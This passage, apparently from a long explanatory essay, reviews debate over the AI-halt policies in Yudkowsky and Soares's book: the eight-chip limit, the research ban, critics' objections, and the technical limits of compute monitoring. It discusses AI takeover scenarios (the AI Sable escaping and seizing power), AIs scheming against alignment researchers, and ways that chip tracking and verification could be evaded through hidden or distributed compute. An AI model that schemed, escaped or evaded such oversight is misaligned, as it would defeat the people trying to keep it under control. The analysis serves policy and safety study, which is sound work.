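Alexander's defence works well for the parts of MIRI's plan that deal with big companies. MIRI's plan and Plan A would both inspect the same few factories and register the same large data centres, and neither would need to search people's homes. Both also assume that governments will act only when the danger has become much clearer to them, which Plan A expects around 2028 or 2029. The loss of liberty would look smaller to people who had come to fear that danger.

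The defence is weaker for the eight-chip limit. Inspecting factories and pharmacies mostly means supervising businesses, whereas a limit on unmonitored chips makes possession an offence. That brings it closer to the cocaine ban, Alexander's example of harmful enforcement. Few people want nine H100s, so anything like a drug war is unlikely at first. But he argues that the public has nothing to fear partly because a single H100 costs $40,000, and that price may not stay high over the decades that the limit would stay fixed.

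His defence hardly applies to the research ban, because Plan A requires companies to publish the kind of work that the book would ban. Controlled medicines have no good equivalent to the ban either, since a chemist can publish a paper about how Xanax works. By the reader's test of when bans escalate, the research ban is the most dangerous part of MIRI's plan, because researchers like to share ideas, many people would sympathise with them, and a forbidden idea is much easier to hide than a data centre.

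Alexander himself sees a problem with a long halt. In *Introducing Plan A*, he writes that modest measures could slow the progress of chips and algorithms, but that stopping it entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower growth across the economy. Plan A avoids the need for either by finishing within a few decades. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that could last at least as long, and without their research ban, better algorithms would undermine the chip limit.

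His fear that governments would adopt only the parts they like also applies to MIRI's plan. A government could keep the chip register and the power to ban research, then refuse foreign inspectors and exempt its own military laboratories. Citizens would give up their freedom to own chips and publish research, and somebody could still build a superintelligence.

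## The objection from safety researchers who accept the danger

Some of the book's best-informed critics think AI could well take over the world, and several want governments to be able to slow its development. They still reject the plan because they believe people can reduce the danger while AI keeps improving. They put much of their hope in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If that research has a good chance of succeeding, a worldwide halt with an eight-chip limit sacrifices a great deal for the safety it adds, but if the research has almost no chance, little other than a halt is worth doing.

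### A sudden jump or gradual progress

Collier counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligence. She objects that the chip proposals "aren't neatly separable" from a particular theory of how it will arrive. In her view they follow from beliefs such as these:

- The danger will come from a single superintelligent AI.
- Other systems won't be able to monitor or counter it.
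- It will be able to improve its own code, so the number of chips it has will hardly matter.

Someone who believes all this has reason to fear even a small cluster. These beliefs are part of a theory called fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from below human ability to far above it. The usual explanation is that an AI good at AI research would improve itself, and the improved version would be even better at that research.

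Collier complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. She points out that AI has improved fairly predictably as developers added computing power. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years in between. She argues that if progress stays gradual, researchers can learn from failures with weaker systems, and humanity gets more than one attempt at a safe superintelligence.

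In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defends this at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He thinks a rapid explosion of intelligence is at least somewhat likely, but says the case for danger works without one. Sable, the AI in the book's extinction story, can't improve itself much until it has defeated humanity, and Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares chose this deliberately. They also write that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs. Harms says he has never heard Yudkowsky seriously suggest that chips hardly matter.

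Harms's argument about chips is stronger. If computing power were irrelevant, a limit on chips would be pointless. The case for the eight-chip limit requires only that the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI will fall and that nobody can predict how far. Human researchers could cause that over twenty years without any AI rewriting its own code.

Collier's objection does more damage to the case for an immediate halt. In a reply to Harms, she concedes that her wording about the intelligence explosion was inaccurate, but she still thinks the book's argument needs a radical break between earlier systems and the first dangerous one. In the book's scenario, an AI called Sable gains the ability and desire to escape during a single night's run, and takes over the world within months. Collier would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of extinction is unacceptably high. But Yudkowsky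 and Soares argue that present methods will certainly fail, and she thinks that can be true only if studying today's AI teaches researchers almost nothing useful about Sable.

Harms, who defends the book, replied that Sable's leap comes from three engineering advances, each about as large as those separating real generations of OpenAI's models. He added that Yudkowsky and Soares consider current alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth, which engineers would get only one chance to deflect, even though they already know a lot about spacecraft.

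Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was giving his own views, offers another analogy. A ruler says his general can never stage a coup, because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but testing the general while he is too weak to seize power doesn't reliably show what he will do once he can. This is a good answer to the idea that gradual progress gives humanity several attempts, but it doesn't show how much people would learn from the earlier tests, which is what Collier and MIRI disagree about.

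Collier also doubts that a particular level of intelligence is enough for an AI to take over the world. The biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that an AI could do the kind of bioengineering in the book's story without many slow laboratory experiments. She thinks there might be a period when AIs surpass human experts across a wide range of abilities but still can't defeat humanity, and what people did during that period would matter a great deal.

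There is some evidence that progress may be less smooth than gradualists expected. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who probably did the most to popularise the idea of a gradual takeoff, put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 percent. In 2022 he said he might raise that to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost. Fast progress in mathematics makes it harder to rely on having decades of warning, though it doesn't establish that an AI will suddenly become able to take over.

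A chip limit can start higher if AI progress is gradual. Governments could set it in the hundreds or thousands, watch what developers achieved just below it, and tighten it when the results became worrying. A sudden jump would give them no such warning, so they would have to choose a low number in advance. But even gradual progress can be too fast for diplomats, who may need years to negotiate a treaty. Someone who expects gradual progress therefore has a good reason to want governments to register chips early, but much less reason to insist on a limit of eight.

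### The cost to the economy

According to Collier, mainstream safety organisations consider the plan unworkable and ruinous for the economy. Harms asks how monitoring chips could do such damage. He accepts that shares in Nvidia and other technology companies would fall, but says a halt would mainly mean missing out on future growth, not becoming poorer.

A commenter on his post wrote that in the autumn of 2025, AI accounted for more than 10 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and perhaps 20 percent of growth in American GDP. The commenter expected a halt to cause a large stock market crash and possibly a small recession. Another commenter warned that even slightly slower growth would do lasting harm to the world's poor, but thought a halt might be justified despite that harm.

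The objection has some force, but it applies to more than the chip plan. One participant expected the index to fall by more than 10 percent under the book's proposal, and thought rival plans would probably have similar, if less severe, effects. The participant described one such plan, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which developers would continue until AI made their research thirty times faster, then stop improving it until they had solved alignment. Any plan with a serious pause would disappoint the same investors. Waiting may also raise the cost of a pause, because more of the economy depends on AI each year.

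### Shlegeris and the years before superintelligence

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, recommends the book in his review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* but suggests skipping its last part. He is surprised that the restrictions might apply to clusters "as small as 8 GPUs". He has heard that the online material contains more detail, but says this doesn't address his concern that the proposals "aren't very good interventions to push for".

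Shlegeris has a lot of sympathy for a narrower version of the book's title, that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But developers might not build it for decades. By then, powerful AI may have been in use for some time, and researchers may have much more experience of AIs that do harmful things nobody intended. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to assume that these changes won't affect the outcome, and that the book says almost nothing to support the assumption.

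He believes the years before superintelligence will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them. One possibility is to have AIs do much of the alignment research. He says the book answers only weak versions of this idea, though he admits that hardly anyone had published the stronger ones.

A commenter thought it unfair to expect answers to unpublished plans. The commenter had read or skimmed nearly every AI safety paper from 2024 and thought the field had no principled understanding of anything. The commenter compared relying on AI to close the gap to hoping to get from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, but after some thought had come to consider this "only moderately crazy".

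Bensinger is more pessimistic. He expects AIs asked to solve alignment to get stuck, work against the researchers, give confident but wrong answers, or visibly make no progress. Plans to automate alignment research depend on a possibility missing from his list, an AI capable enough to help but weak enough for people to supervise. In 2025, nobody could be sure whether such an AI would exist.

Two people in the discussion under Shlegeris's review estimated the odds. The more optimistic one guessed that there would be about an even chance of avoiding an AI takeover if developers devoted even 5 percent of their effort to well-chosen alignment work. The other had never heard a remotely realistic story in which things went well without a long delay, and gave slightly superhuman AIs a 5 to 15 percent chance of helping humanity agree to such a delay. Both thought there was only about a 25 percent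 chance that developers would have more than a year to spend on safety before rivals caught up.

When asked for a realistic story, the optimist imagined the American government and the leading companies gaining several extra years. They use the time to build AI about as capable as the best human experts, keep it under strict control, and test whether it is scheming against them. Eventually they trust it enough to let it align its successors. The pessimist pointed out that several extra years was already a long delay. By the end, the two were arguing mostly about when a pause should come and how long it should last.

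Shlegeris dislikes the chip limit, but he still wants people to demand an extremely low probability of extinction from AI developers, and he says the industry isn't on track to meet that standard. He doesn't explain in the review how anyone would enforce the demand. A government that wanted to stop a careless developer would need to know where that developer's chips were, so his position gives him a reason to support at least some chip tracking.

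### MacAskill and many measures at once

Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, posted a short negative review on Twitter. The book demands that governments make it illegal for companies to go on developing AI as they have been. MacAskill called this "extremely unlikely to happen" and said it "could be actively harmful if implemented poorly". For example, if the leading developers stopped, others could catch up, and more companies would be racing if work resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He also thought the proposal distracted from technical and policy work that people could do now.

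That passage doesn't mention chips, but a reader suggested that MacAskill had meant to criticise an immediate global ban that relied on crude tools, such as forbidding anyone to own more than eight GPUs. MacAskill agreed that he had worded the sentence poorly and that the reader had clarified it. He also denied opposing government monitoring of computing power, saying that "society having more options and levers just seems great to me".

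His point about rivals catching up is a weak objection to MIRI's plan, because the plan would stop those rivals too. It applies much better to a national ban or to a treaty that some countries evade.

MacAskill's main premise is that the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high. He gives 1 to 40 percent as an example range, and has put his own estimate between 1 and 10 percent. At that level of risk, he favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many technical and political measures that each help a little, including some to slow AI down at the critical time. He wants to avoid measures that make other dangers worse, such as a small group using AI to seize power. He also fears that people who accept the book's picture may neglect easier gains.

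His best guess is that during the critical time, once AI fully automates AI research, developers will make three to five years of progress in one year. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger intelligence explosion. Partly for this reason, he leaned towards thinking that slightly faster progress in 2025 would be good. If AI began to automate research sooner, it would have fewer chips to use, so the explosion would be smaller, and society would also recognize the danger earlier. Limits on chip production could also make the explosion smaller, although MIRI's plan would let supervised chip factories keep operating.

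MacAskill does not object to international agreements in principle. His posts include *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* and *My favourite version of an international AGI project*.

MacAskill suggests that governments could ban particular kinds of AI instead of imposing a general halt. The bans might cover systems trained on long tasks or systems that act with a lot of independence. Mowshowitz replies that such piecemeal bans don't work technically, though he doesn't explain why. They would be harder to check than a chip limit. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but would have to examine the training itself to find out whether a developer was making an AI more independent.

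Bensinger began his reply to the review by mistakenly assuming that MacAskill wanted governments to sit back and considered chip monitoring a bad idea. After others objected, he added a note to his post apologising if he had misread him. His other arguments don't depend on the mistake. He says that dismissing a policy as unlikely can help to make it unlikely, and that work on chip monitoring shouldn't get in the way of other safety work. He also argues that even MacAskill's optimistic view leaves a serious chance of disaster, and that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing unless they were desperate.

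MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a one in ten chance. He said someone could logically believe that the risk was 10 percent and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knew of nobody who did. His answer shows a gap in the plane analogy, because the passengers can stay at home, while MacAskill is asking whether a campaign to ground every plane in the world would save more people than better maintenance would.

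One blogger, who wrote a long essay against the book's near-certainty, agrees with MacAskill's general approach and estimates the risk of a misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 percent. The blogger multiplied five guesses to get this figure: a 90 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, a 30 percent chance that better alignment methods then fail too, a 40 percent chance that people don't shut AI down after a near-disaster, and an 80 percent chance that the AI can defeat humanity.

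The essay is about the probability of disaster and doesn't argue against the chip limit, but the blogger's fourth guess, the chance that governments will stop AI after a sufficiently frightening event, is relevant to it. Without any chance of a shutdown, the same calculation gives a risk of about 6.5 percent, and including that chance cuts the risk by more than half. Governments could stop AI much more easily if they already knew where the chips were.

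### A worked example

A critic who writes as Nomads Vagabonds accepted the book's first two parts but thought its policy demands unreasonable. The critic argued that someone who expects an apocalypse should compromise, because even a 1 percent reduction in risk is worth pursuing. Mowshowitz calls this a "math problem". Compromise makes sense if the smaller measures work, but Yudkowsky and Soares think those measures would make very little difference.

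The following numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance of an AI takeover if nobody does any more safety work, and let *s* be the chance that incremental work prevents a takeover that would otherwise happen. The risk after incremental work is *p* × (1 − *s*). Suppose a worldwide halt would remove nine-tenths of the original risk. It would also do harm through delayed medicines, slower growth and abuses of power. Suppose this harm is as bad as 5 extra percentage points of takeover risk. The total loss from a halt is then 0.1*p* plus 5 percentage points.

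The last column of the table gives the chance of success a campaign for a halt would need to be a better choice than incremental work, for a campaigner who has to choose between them. If the campaign fails, nobody does the incremental work and the risk stays at *p*.

| Original risk (*p*) | Chance incremental work succeeds (*s*) | Loss with incremental work | Loss with a halt | Better outcome | Chance of success a halt campaign needs |
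|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 90 points | 14.5 points | Halt | 6% |
| 95% | 50% | 47.5 points | 14.5 points | Halt | 59% |
| 95% | 90% | 9.5 points | 14.5 points | Incremental work | No chance is high enough |
| 20% | 5% | 19 points | 7 points | Halt | 8% |
| 20% | 50% | 10 points | 7 points | Halt | 77% |
| 3% | 50% | 1.5 points | 5.3 points | Incremental work | No chance is high enough |

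The original risk matters less to the campaigner than the chance that incremental work succeeds. Reducing the risk from 95 to 20 percent, when incremental work has a 5 percent chance of success, raises the required chance only from 6 to 8 percent. Raising incremental work's chance of success from 5 to 50 percent makes a much larger difference. The harm done by a halt rules it out in two rows, one where the original risk is very low and one where incremental work is very likely to succeed.

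The fifth row may explain how someone can fear AI and prefer a halt, yet still refuse to campaign for one. With a 20 percent risk and a 50 percent chance that incremental work succeeds, a halt gives the better outcome. But a campaign for a halt would need a 77 percent chance of success to justify giving up the incremental work, and hardly anyone thinks a worldwide halt is that likely.

Real campaigners don't face such a strict choice. One group can work on alignment while another lobbies for a treaty, and a halt would give alignment researchers more time. If Bensinger is right that these efforts hardly compete, even a small chance of a halt is worth pursuing. MacAskill worries that they compete for attention and political support. The example also treats the halt as a single package, but governments could begin with the chip register alone.

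### Where the two sides part

After a longer conversation with Shlegeris, Bensinger concluded that MacAskill probably agreed with MIRI on much of what mattered most for policy. Both seemed to think that a slowdown could be good in principle, that governments should get much more involved, and that computing power should be monitored extensively. Shlegeris accepted that weaker claims like these matter most for decisions. But he said reviewers were entitled to respond to the much stronger claim the book emphasised, that superintelligence built on current trends would almost certainly kill everyone.

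Critics who object to the book's certainty don't all favor the same policy. Shlegeris says his main complaints are very similar to those of MacAskill and Kelsey Piper, yet Piper still wants the United States to ban companies from building superintelligence.

The deepest disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident that, without a moratorium, all the work people might do with help from advanced AI and some extra time would be too little to make a difference. A reader replied by asking why anyone should be confident that this work would be enough to make a moratorium unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares put the burden on those who want to continue AI development. They defend the eight-chip limit the same way, because they see no good reason to find out how many chips are safe.

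MacAskill and Shlegeris think incremental work has a reasonable chance of being enough, and they judge a halt partly by how likely governments are to adopt it. Mowshowitz, who also thinks smaller changes can help, suggests that people with this view pursue those changes while saying openly that they would support a halt. In practice, this would mean that safety researchers lobby for chip tracking now and say in advance what would persuade them to support a halt.

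## Technical disputes over thresholds, hidden chips and falling computing needs

Hardly any researchers in compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips it needs, seem to have responded to the book directly. MIRI's own staff did most of the published technical work on the plan's limits, and some of it is critical. People on internet forums argued about the eight-chip limit, in one case with a contributor to the book's website. Research on algorithmic progress, distributed training and verification mostly doesn't mention the book, but it tests assumptions the plan depends on.

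### What sixteen chips can do

Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach 1e22 FLOP, where the draft treaty begins to require reports, and about five years to reach 1e24 FLOP, where the ban on training begins. This assumes that each chip runs at 40 percent of its full speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, since chips in real training spend part of their time waiting for data. Eight chips, the book's limit, would take twice as long.

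Scher and colleagues get the shorter times of about a week and two years because they assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, and run at 50 percent of full speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. The treaty counts an 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who used the faster arithmetic would also reach the legal limits sooner.

| Unmonitored chips | Number format and share of full speed | Time to 1e22 FLOP (reports required) | Time to 1e23 FLOP (ban on further training of existing models) | Time to 1e24 FLOP (ban on training new models) |
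|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16-bit, 40% | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 8 H100s | 16-bit, 40% | 37 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 16 H100s | 8-bit, 50% | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 8 H100s | 8-bit, 50% | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |

A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would pass 1e24 FLOP in about seven hours, so the limit separates small owners from the companies that train frontier models.

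The margin is much smaller for further training of an existing model. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could reach the 1e23 FLOP limit on such training within six months, or in 73 days on the optimistic assumptions. Scher and colleagues defend the 16-chip limit with the times needed to reach 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, but don't give the time for 1e23. They consider further training important because developers have already released the weights of many powerful models and governments can't recall them. They hope at least to prevent large modifications. Lowering the limit to eight chips would help a little, but an owner could still reach 1e23 FLOP in a year or less.

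### How quickly the margin shrinks

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, and they say the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor would fall at the same rate. A threshold of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. If this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The team doubts that governments could monitor such computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

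The newest broad estimate is considerably faster. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimates that computing needs fall about tenfold a year. His figure includes gains from better training data and from the extra training that developers give a model after its first long run. He thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold a year.

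The table below applies several rates to a model that needs 1e24 FLOP today, which 16 H100s would take five years to train.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Training time after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until one H100 can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 years | 15 months | 7.5 months | 4 years |
| Threefold | 20 months | 7 months | 10 weeks | 2.5 years |
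| Tenfold | 6 months | 18 days | 2 days | 14 months |
| Fiftyfold | 5 weeks | 18 hours | 21 minutes | 8.5 months |

If the computing needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold a year, the gap between the book's limit of eight chips and the treaty's 16 equals less than four months of progress. The choice between them therefore matters much less than whether governments can slow the research that reduces computing needs.

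The drafters consider a model trained with 1e24 FLOP safe with current algorithms. The largest models of 2025 took up to about 6e26 FLOP, judging by a comparison in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Sixteen H100s can do about 2e23 FLOP in a year, 3,000 times less. That gap would close in about three and a half years if computing needs fell tenfold a year, or in a little over seven if they fell threefold.

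These calculations assume that research continues as before, but there are reasons to think a small cluster would make slower progress during a halt. Ho himself finds the tenfold figure hard to explain. Over the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency, although the two models' designs don't look that different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data, including distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a more capable "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with about 3 percent of the computation. During a halt, the owner of a small cluster could still distill existing models, but nobody would be training better ones to distill.

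Some improvements also help large training runs far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that at 1e16 FLOP, a tiny run by modern standards, better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold gain over a decade, less than hardware did. From the same experiments, Ho derives a gain of 2.23-fold a year at 1e23 FLOP, about the amount of computing 16 H100s could do in six months. This is probably the most relevant rate for a small owner, but it leaves out gains from better data and later stages of training. It also relies on extrapolation, because the largest experiments used only about 1e18 FLOP.

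Other evidence points to faster change. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis that MIRI also lists on its technical governance site, estimates how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. The analyst took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of ability on a set of benchmarks, drew a line through those that had reached it with the least computing power. The median rate of decline was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was nearly sixtyfold. After considering other evidence, the analyst settled on about twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to two hundredfold.

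A critic replied that the method was unreliable because its results for individual levels ranged from almost no progress in a year to a gain of many thousandfold. The critic also suspected that two unusually inefficient models had inflated the average. The analyst removed them and still got sixteenfold and forty-fourfold, so the critic withdrew that point. The critic's other objections still apply. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and many of them use more computing power to answer a question, which the analysis doesn't count. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

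Researchers disagree widely about how fast computing needs fall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a similar calculation and found a yearly drop of between twofold and four hundredfold, with a median of about tenfold, but it calls the method quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 study that found twofold to sixfold. Even the lowest estimate is a problem for a halt that may last decades, because at twofold a year, one H100 could in ten years do work that takes a thousand today. A fixed limit can last for decades only if the research ban works.

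### Desktop graphics cards

One forum participant called it a straw man to say the book would forbid "more than 8 GPUs". They said the book suggests that number as a point at which international monitors might begin to care what the chips are doing. They also worried that readers would think of gaming hardware, and quoted the website's comparison between an H100 and a consumer CPU.

Another participant replied that the comparison with CPUs made no sense, since the rule would affect people with powerful graphics cards first. Someone who had helped write the website passage conceded much of this, saying that the gap between an H100 and the best consumer GPUs is not a thousandfold and probably not even tenfold. They expected Nvidia's desktop AI cards to be controlled, but were not confident, because the draft treaty leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to its technical body.

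The contributor still defended the comparison with ordinary computers as a guide to how burdensome the treaty would be. They argued that a ban on the best consumer graphics cards would be tolerable, but a ban on laptops would be extremely burdensome or impossible. They guessed that an H100 is between three and 300 times better at AI tasks than most laptops, and admitted that they knew of no good published source.

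The straw-man complaint is partly fair, because the plan restricts unmonitored chips and lets owners keep monitored ones. But the critics were right about the hardware. If governments counted a desktop card as a third of an H100, an owner could have 24 cards under the book's limit and 48 under the treaty's. Gaming requires far fewer, though a small animation studio or university laboratory might have that many.

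Speed is also an imperfect measure of what a card can do. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, while Nvidia's RTX 5080 gaming card has 16 and the RTX 5090 has 32. A card with less memory can hold less of a model. Scher and colleagues count operations per second because they think memory matters less. A room full of gaming cards would therefore probably be less useful for training a large model than its official total suggests.

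Falling prices may eventually bring more hobbyists near the limit. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says the price of computing speed falls 30 percent a year. At that rate, hardware equal to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten. The treaty's restrictions on designing better chips would presumably slow the decline.

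### Training over the internet

Developers put their chips in one building because chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years with the simplest method and a typical household upload speed. Researchers have found ways to train models while exchanging far less data.

Developers have distributed AI training for two different purposes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Large companies want to link several data centres for a single run, and communities of smaller developers want to pool their hardware over the internet. The companies' sites remain easy to find because each is very large. Small, scattered sets of chips are a greater problem for a plan that leaves them unmonitored.

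Alexander argues that decentralised training runs aren't a threat yet. He says the largest successful one reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used specialised AI chips. He also cites Plan A, which estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. He concludes that even the Chinese government couldn't do this in secret.

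His first figure matches Epoch AI's finding in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier runs. Their computing power had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at frontier scale with some loss of efficiency, but doubts that these projects will gather enough chips this decade.

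However, MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit below the frontier, banning training above 1e24 FLOP. The largest internet training runs in Epoch AI's survey used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, so the biggest had already reached more than half that limit. Alexander's figure is reassuring about Plan A, which would let companies keep training at the frontier, but much less so about MIRI's plan.

The estimate of 5 to 10 percent is harder to check. Epoch AI's closest comparison is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it performed 2.4e18 operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Over 100 days, that speed would yield about 2e25 FLOP, as much as training GPT-4 took but well short of what frontier models used in 2025. This supports Alexander's view that secretly training a frontier model on household devices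 is implausible, although it doesn't test his percentage. The same network would pass MIRI's threshold in about five days, but a project with so many volunteers could hardly stay secret.

MIRI's own research supports the worry about scattered chips. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the 16-chip limit would not by itself prevent distributed training at a banned scale, and proposes changing the criteria for which clusters must be registered.

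*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a more general paper on chip controls, takes a similar view. It calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile" and warns that governments could, within a decade, lose the ability to detect such training. It also reports the view of a sceptic, Mueller, that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

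Mueller's conclusion goes beyond the evidence from existing training runs, which still mostly use specialised chips from a few factories. The draft treaty's definition of a cluster already covers chips that work together over a network, so the dispute is about whether inspectors would notice them. The chip limit would do little to help inspectors find small sites, so they would have to rely on sales records and whistleblowers.

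### Finding the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the world had AI computing power equal to about 15.7 million H100 chips in late 2025. If inspectors lost track of 1 percent of it, the equivalent of about 157,000 H100s would be missing. That is more than the roughly 100,000 that the book says one of the most powerful models of 2025 needed. Governments would therefore have to account for nearly all the chips to rule out a secret project of that size by counting alone.

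Inspectors could do more than count chips, because the largest sites are very hard to hide. But Scher and colleagues aren't sure how easily inspectors could find a site with 1,000 chips, and they expect smaller ones to be harder. So the plan is stronger against one large secret data centre than against many small ones, where it depends on distributed training remaining difficult.

One objection is that governments could ignore old chips, since new ones will soon make up most of the world's supply. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

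The drafters considered searching for chips in stages. Governments would declare every site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, every site with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. This would suit inspectors who are still learning the job, but it would give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

Governments would have to track AI chips much better than they do under existing export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that American officials had no reliable way of knowing who held the chips after export. In one reported case, a smuggler moved 2,400 of them to China, which is 150 times the treaty's limit but far too few to train a frontier model.

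Monitoring factories would be easier. The plan in the November 2025 report would let the United States and China cap annual AI chip production. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so any hidden stock would gradually wear out during a long halt if nobody could replace it.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to tell whether it is running an existing model, which the treaty allows, or training a new one. Scher and colleagues suggest relying on the fact that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. If inspectors made sure that only slow cables linked the chips, the operator could run an existing model for customers but couldn't easily train a new one.

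Distributed training is designed to let chips train over slow connections, so progress in it weakens this method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites other researchers' warning that network restrictions are of "increasingly questionable" use, because developers can now spread large training runs over connections about a hundred times slower. The same progress makes it harder to find small clusters as well as to check large ones.

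Training has also come to look more like ordinary use. To improve a model's reasoning, developers have it write many answers, then score the answers and adjust the model towards the better ones. In one internet project that Epoch AI describes, the machines writing answers used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. An inspector who saw only that chips were producing text would learn little about whether they were training a model or serving users.

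Scher and colleagues also propose resident inspectors, cameras and reruns of declared jobs, none of which depend on network speed. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world. But nuclear inspectors have had decades to develop their equipment, while much of the research on verifying AI would take place after governments had signed the agreement, led by its technical body.

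The use of existing models may be the hardest thing to check. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an old one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In 2025, they didn't think existing models were capable enough for this to matter much. They acknowledge that if models could automate a large part of AI research, the agreement would need more invasive controls on how people use them.

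That assumption quickly became outdated. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page of the group's findings, includes a July 2026 report on the developers of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was helping them. A treaty that let people freely run the models of 2026 would therefore give anyone trying to improve algorithms a more capable assistant than the drafters had in mind, though the finding doesn't show that a model could make itself superintelligent.

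### Controls built into the chips

Some researchers would put part of the inspector's job inside the chip. CNAS calls such features hardware-enabled mechanisms and points out that they are already common. An iPhone has one that stops it from running unauthorised software. CNAS describes three that could be useful for AI chips:

- **Location checks.** A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives the greatest distance the chip could be from the server.
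- **Connection limits.** The chip can communicate at high speed with only a certain number of others, which limits the size of the cluster an owner can build.
- **Licences.** The chip uses up a licence as it works, and it slows down or stops when the licence runs out.

Location checks would be better for enforcing export controls than for enforcing the eight-chip limit. They can show that a chip hasn't left the country, but not how many chips its owner keeps in the same room. Connection limits come closest to the book's proposal, because they would restrict the size of a cluster without anyone having to visit it.

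Under consolidation, inspectors know what the chips are doing because they control access to the building. Built-in controls restrict the chip itself, so owners could keep their hardware where it was and inspectors might see less of their data. But the controls work only on chips that have them, and CNAS warned in 2024 that existing versions needed much stronger protection against well-funded attackers with physical access to the hardware. A government secretly trying to build superintelligence would be such an attacker.

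Scher and colleagues expect that adding controls to old chips would take one to two years, plus the time needed to develop the controls, and only if governments were already tracking the chips. They don't trust remote checks on chips that nobody has located, because an owner could decline to install the necessary update. Governments would therefore still have to find the world's chips, though built-in controls might later make it unnecessary to keep the chips in declared buildings.

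The physicist Anthony Aguirre is more optimistic. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a 2025 essay, he argues that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version of his scheme. He would cap the total computation behind any AI's output at 1e27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit for training. He would also cap a model's running speed at 1e20 operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. Only a few large companies would come near these limits, so he thinks it would avoid intrusive surveillance.

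The higher caps make Aguirre's plan easier to enforce but much less cautious, because companies could train models larger than any that existed in 2025. Technical progress is a problem for his plan too. He admits that as chips improve, his rules would cover smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps even single GPUs, and that better algorithms might require a lower cap or make computing power largely irrelevant. He sees this as a reason to use the controls while they still work.

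### Defining banned research

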